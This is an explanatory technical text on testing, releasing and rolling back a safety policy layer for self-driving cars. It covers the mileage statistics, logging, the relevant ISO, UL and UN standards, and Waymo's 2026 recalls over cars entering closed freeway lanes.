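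### How many kilometres are enough

Suppose a team wants to show that its layer makes fewer than one false intervention per 10,000 kilometres. If false interventions occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the chance of having none in L kilometres is

e^(−λL)

With λ = 1/10,000, this falls to 5% at L = 29,957. If the team drives about 30,000 kilometres without a false intervention, it can therefore claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. Each false intervention raises the distance required:

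| False interventions | Kilometres needed for the same claim |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts driving. If it keeps driving until the results look good, a bad layer has more chances to pass.

A layer that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. If its true rate is one false intervention per 20,000 kilometres, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 kilometres without one. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about one per 285,000 kilometres.

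The test distance must also be driven in conditions relevant to the policy. A fog policy has little opportunity to cause errors in sunshine, so its 30,000 kilometres must be in fog. If 1% of normal driving is in fog, reaching that distance takes 3 million kilometres of normal driving. Simulation and deliberate trips to foggy areas are more practical, although neither is a random sample of normal driving.

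The count starts again after any change that could affect the layer's decisions. That includes changes to the policies, the perception model, the planner or the position of a sensor. A team that releases every two weeks would need about 11 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, to repeat this one test for each release.

Replaying recorded drives can save some of that work. The layer doesn't affect the car in shadow running, so engineers can run a new version on the old recordings and review every decision that has changed. But a recording they have used to correct a policy is no longer an independent test of that policy.

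Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unacceptable layer will pass by luck. A layer with exactly the unacceptable rate has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If a team tests ten new versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The safety records should therefore include the failed attempts.

Even a successful test doesn't measure how dangerous each false intervention is. To show with the same confidence that the layer causes fewer than one crash per 100 million kilometres, the team would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without one. No team will drive that far before release, so the case for the layer's safety has to rely partly on the limits that keep each intervention mild.

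### Releasing and reversing changes

A policy file can change how a car drives as much as new code can, so it needs the same controls. Each release should have a version number and a digital signature, and the car should reject a file that someone has altered. An old policy still has a valid signature, so the car also needs a list of the versions it may use.

That list should cover combinations of versions. A policy that worked with one version of the planner may fail with the next if the new version renames a field or changes its unit. It is safer to approve the policies, layer, driving stack and map as one set, and to install it only when the car is parked.

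A staged rollout begins with a small group of cars. One possible sequence is shadow running, then gentle interventions in a few cars, then full authority in those cars, and finally the rest of the fleet. Each stage needs a target distance and a written condition for stopping the rollout. Ten cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day take 15 days to cover 30,000 kilometres, so a one-day trial can reveal only common faults. The Tesla update described earlier had such a fault. It went to a limited group, and drivers reported the unwanted braking the next morning.

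Rollback means returning to the previous approved policy set. Cars should keep that set on board so they don't depend on a download during an emergency. Engineers should also practise the rollback before they need it. A rollback can restore a fault that the new version had corrected. If neither version is safe in some situation, the remaining choice is to keep the cars out of it.

To investigate an intervention, engineers need the value before and after each change. If a gate can modify the layer's request, they need that request as well. For the fog policy in the previous section, a log entry might contain:

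| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Value before the change | Maximum speed 50 km/h |
| Value the layer requested | 30 km/h |
| Value the gate released after one second | 45 km/h |
| Reason | Fog policy, version 12 |
| Input and its age | Fog reading, 0.4 seconds old |
| Approved set of software | Version numbers of the layer, stack and map |
| End of the intervention | Time, final value and cause, such as expiry |

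The log should also include decisions not to intervene, at least in summary, because otherwise nobody can investigate a missed hazard. At 200 bytes per decision and ten decisions a second, the log grows by only 72 megabytes in a ten-hour day. Camera and lidar recordings are far larger, so the car might save only the half-minute before and after each intervention. Separate software should write the log so that the log survives if the layer crashes.

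### What the standards require

As of 2025, the current editions of the main safety standards were ISO 26262 from 2018, ISO 21448 from 2022 and the third edition of UL 4600 from 2023. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Their requirements for a policy layer depend on what the layer can do to the car, so a layer that only logs can meet them much more easily than one that can brake.

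ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. A team must consider what could happen if the layer braked for no reason or failed to brake. The team rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how well people could control the outcome. Hazards that need special measures get a rating from A to D, which determines how strict the development and testing must be. The standard recommends fault injection, most strongly for the highest ratings.

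The standard also allows a team to divide a strict requirement between two components, but only if they are sufficiently independent. That condition would be hard to meet for perception errors if the policy layer relies on the stack's own obstacle list. The team must also show that less critical software can't interfere with the layer, for example by overwriting its memory or using up its computing time.

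ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design or the sensors are not good enough for the situation. The Cruise car's pull-over is an example, since Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind it. For a policy layer, the team has to identify conditions in which a correct rule could do harm, test the layer under those conditions, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring the cars after release.

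UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It also requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a limit on false interventions, so the team has to choose one, justify it and measure whether the cars stay within it. When the layer changes, the team has to review every part of the argument that depended on the old version.

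UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, is binding in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. It requires manufacturers to have an audited process for identifying software versions, protecting updates from tampering, checking that updates are compatible with the vehicle and assessing whether they affect its approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. A policy file that changes how an approved system drives should go through the same process.

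UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive in a motorway lane while a person remains available to take over. It sets requirements for emergency manoeuvres, for handing control to the driver and for stopping safely if the driver doesn't respond. The vehicle must record events such as emergency manoeuvres and requests to take over. A policy layer in such a car must not block any of these functions. UN regulators had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. A team that needs approval should therefore check which regulations now apply in each market.

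### Restricting cars until a fix is ready

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show what a company can do when its software has a dangerous fault and no fix is ready. Public sources do not show whether a separate policy layer was involved in either case. Waymo has described a validation layer that checks every trajectory, but did not mention one in its filing for the first recall.

That filing, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

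For the second recall, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes and 4,488 recalled vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit before the company stopped freeway driving in every market, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
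| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
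| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California restricts Waymo's freeway driving |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second recall, with the fix unfinished |

The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It returned to freeways gradually. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported at the end of July that Bay Area freeway trips would restart within days, about five weeks after Waymo had begun to resume freeway driving.

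The November incidents show that the June changes did not solve the whole problem. It is unclear whether the same fault came back, because Waymo describes the new cases only as unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on the remedy.

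For now, the ban on freeway driving takes the place of a fix. It is much easier to check than a policy about closed lanes, because the car needs only a route and a map that labels freeways correctly. To avoid closed lanes, it would have to recognise cones, signs and police vehicles in many arrangements. However, the ban rules out all freeway trips, including the safe ones, and the cars drive more on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians.

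The mileage calculation also has a weakness. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so their failures aren't independent. The 13 events behind the June recall, for example, happened on only three days, seven of them on one day in one region. A fleet could drive 30,000 kilometres in an afternoon without a failure and then have several on the first night of roadworks. Teams testing a policy about closed lanes should count different closures as well as kilometres.

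A correction needs the same scrutiny as the original software. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating an earlier Waymo update meant to make its cars wait behind school buses flashing their red lights. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo had announced that this fix was in place. Before lifting a restriction, a team should replay every recorded failure with the new software, test variations of each one, and only then return a few cars to the restricted roads.

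The team should also prepare and test the restriction before it is needed, including how it handles cars already on the freeway. If the policy forbade every freeway lane at once, the layer might stop a car in moving traffic. The policy should instead block new freeway trips immediately and direct cars already on the freeway to the next open exit.
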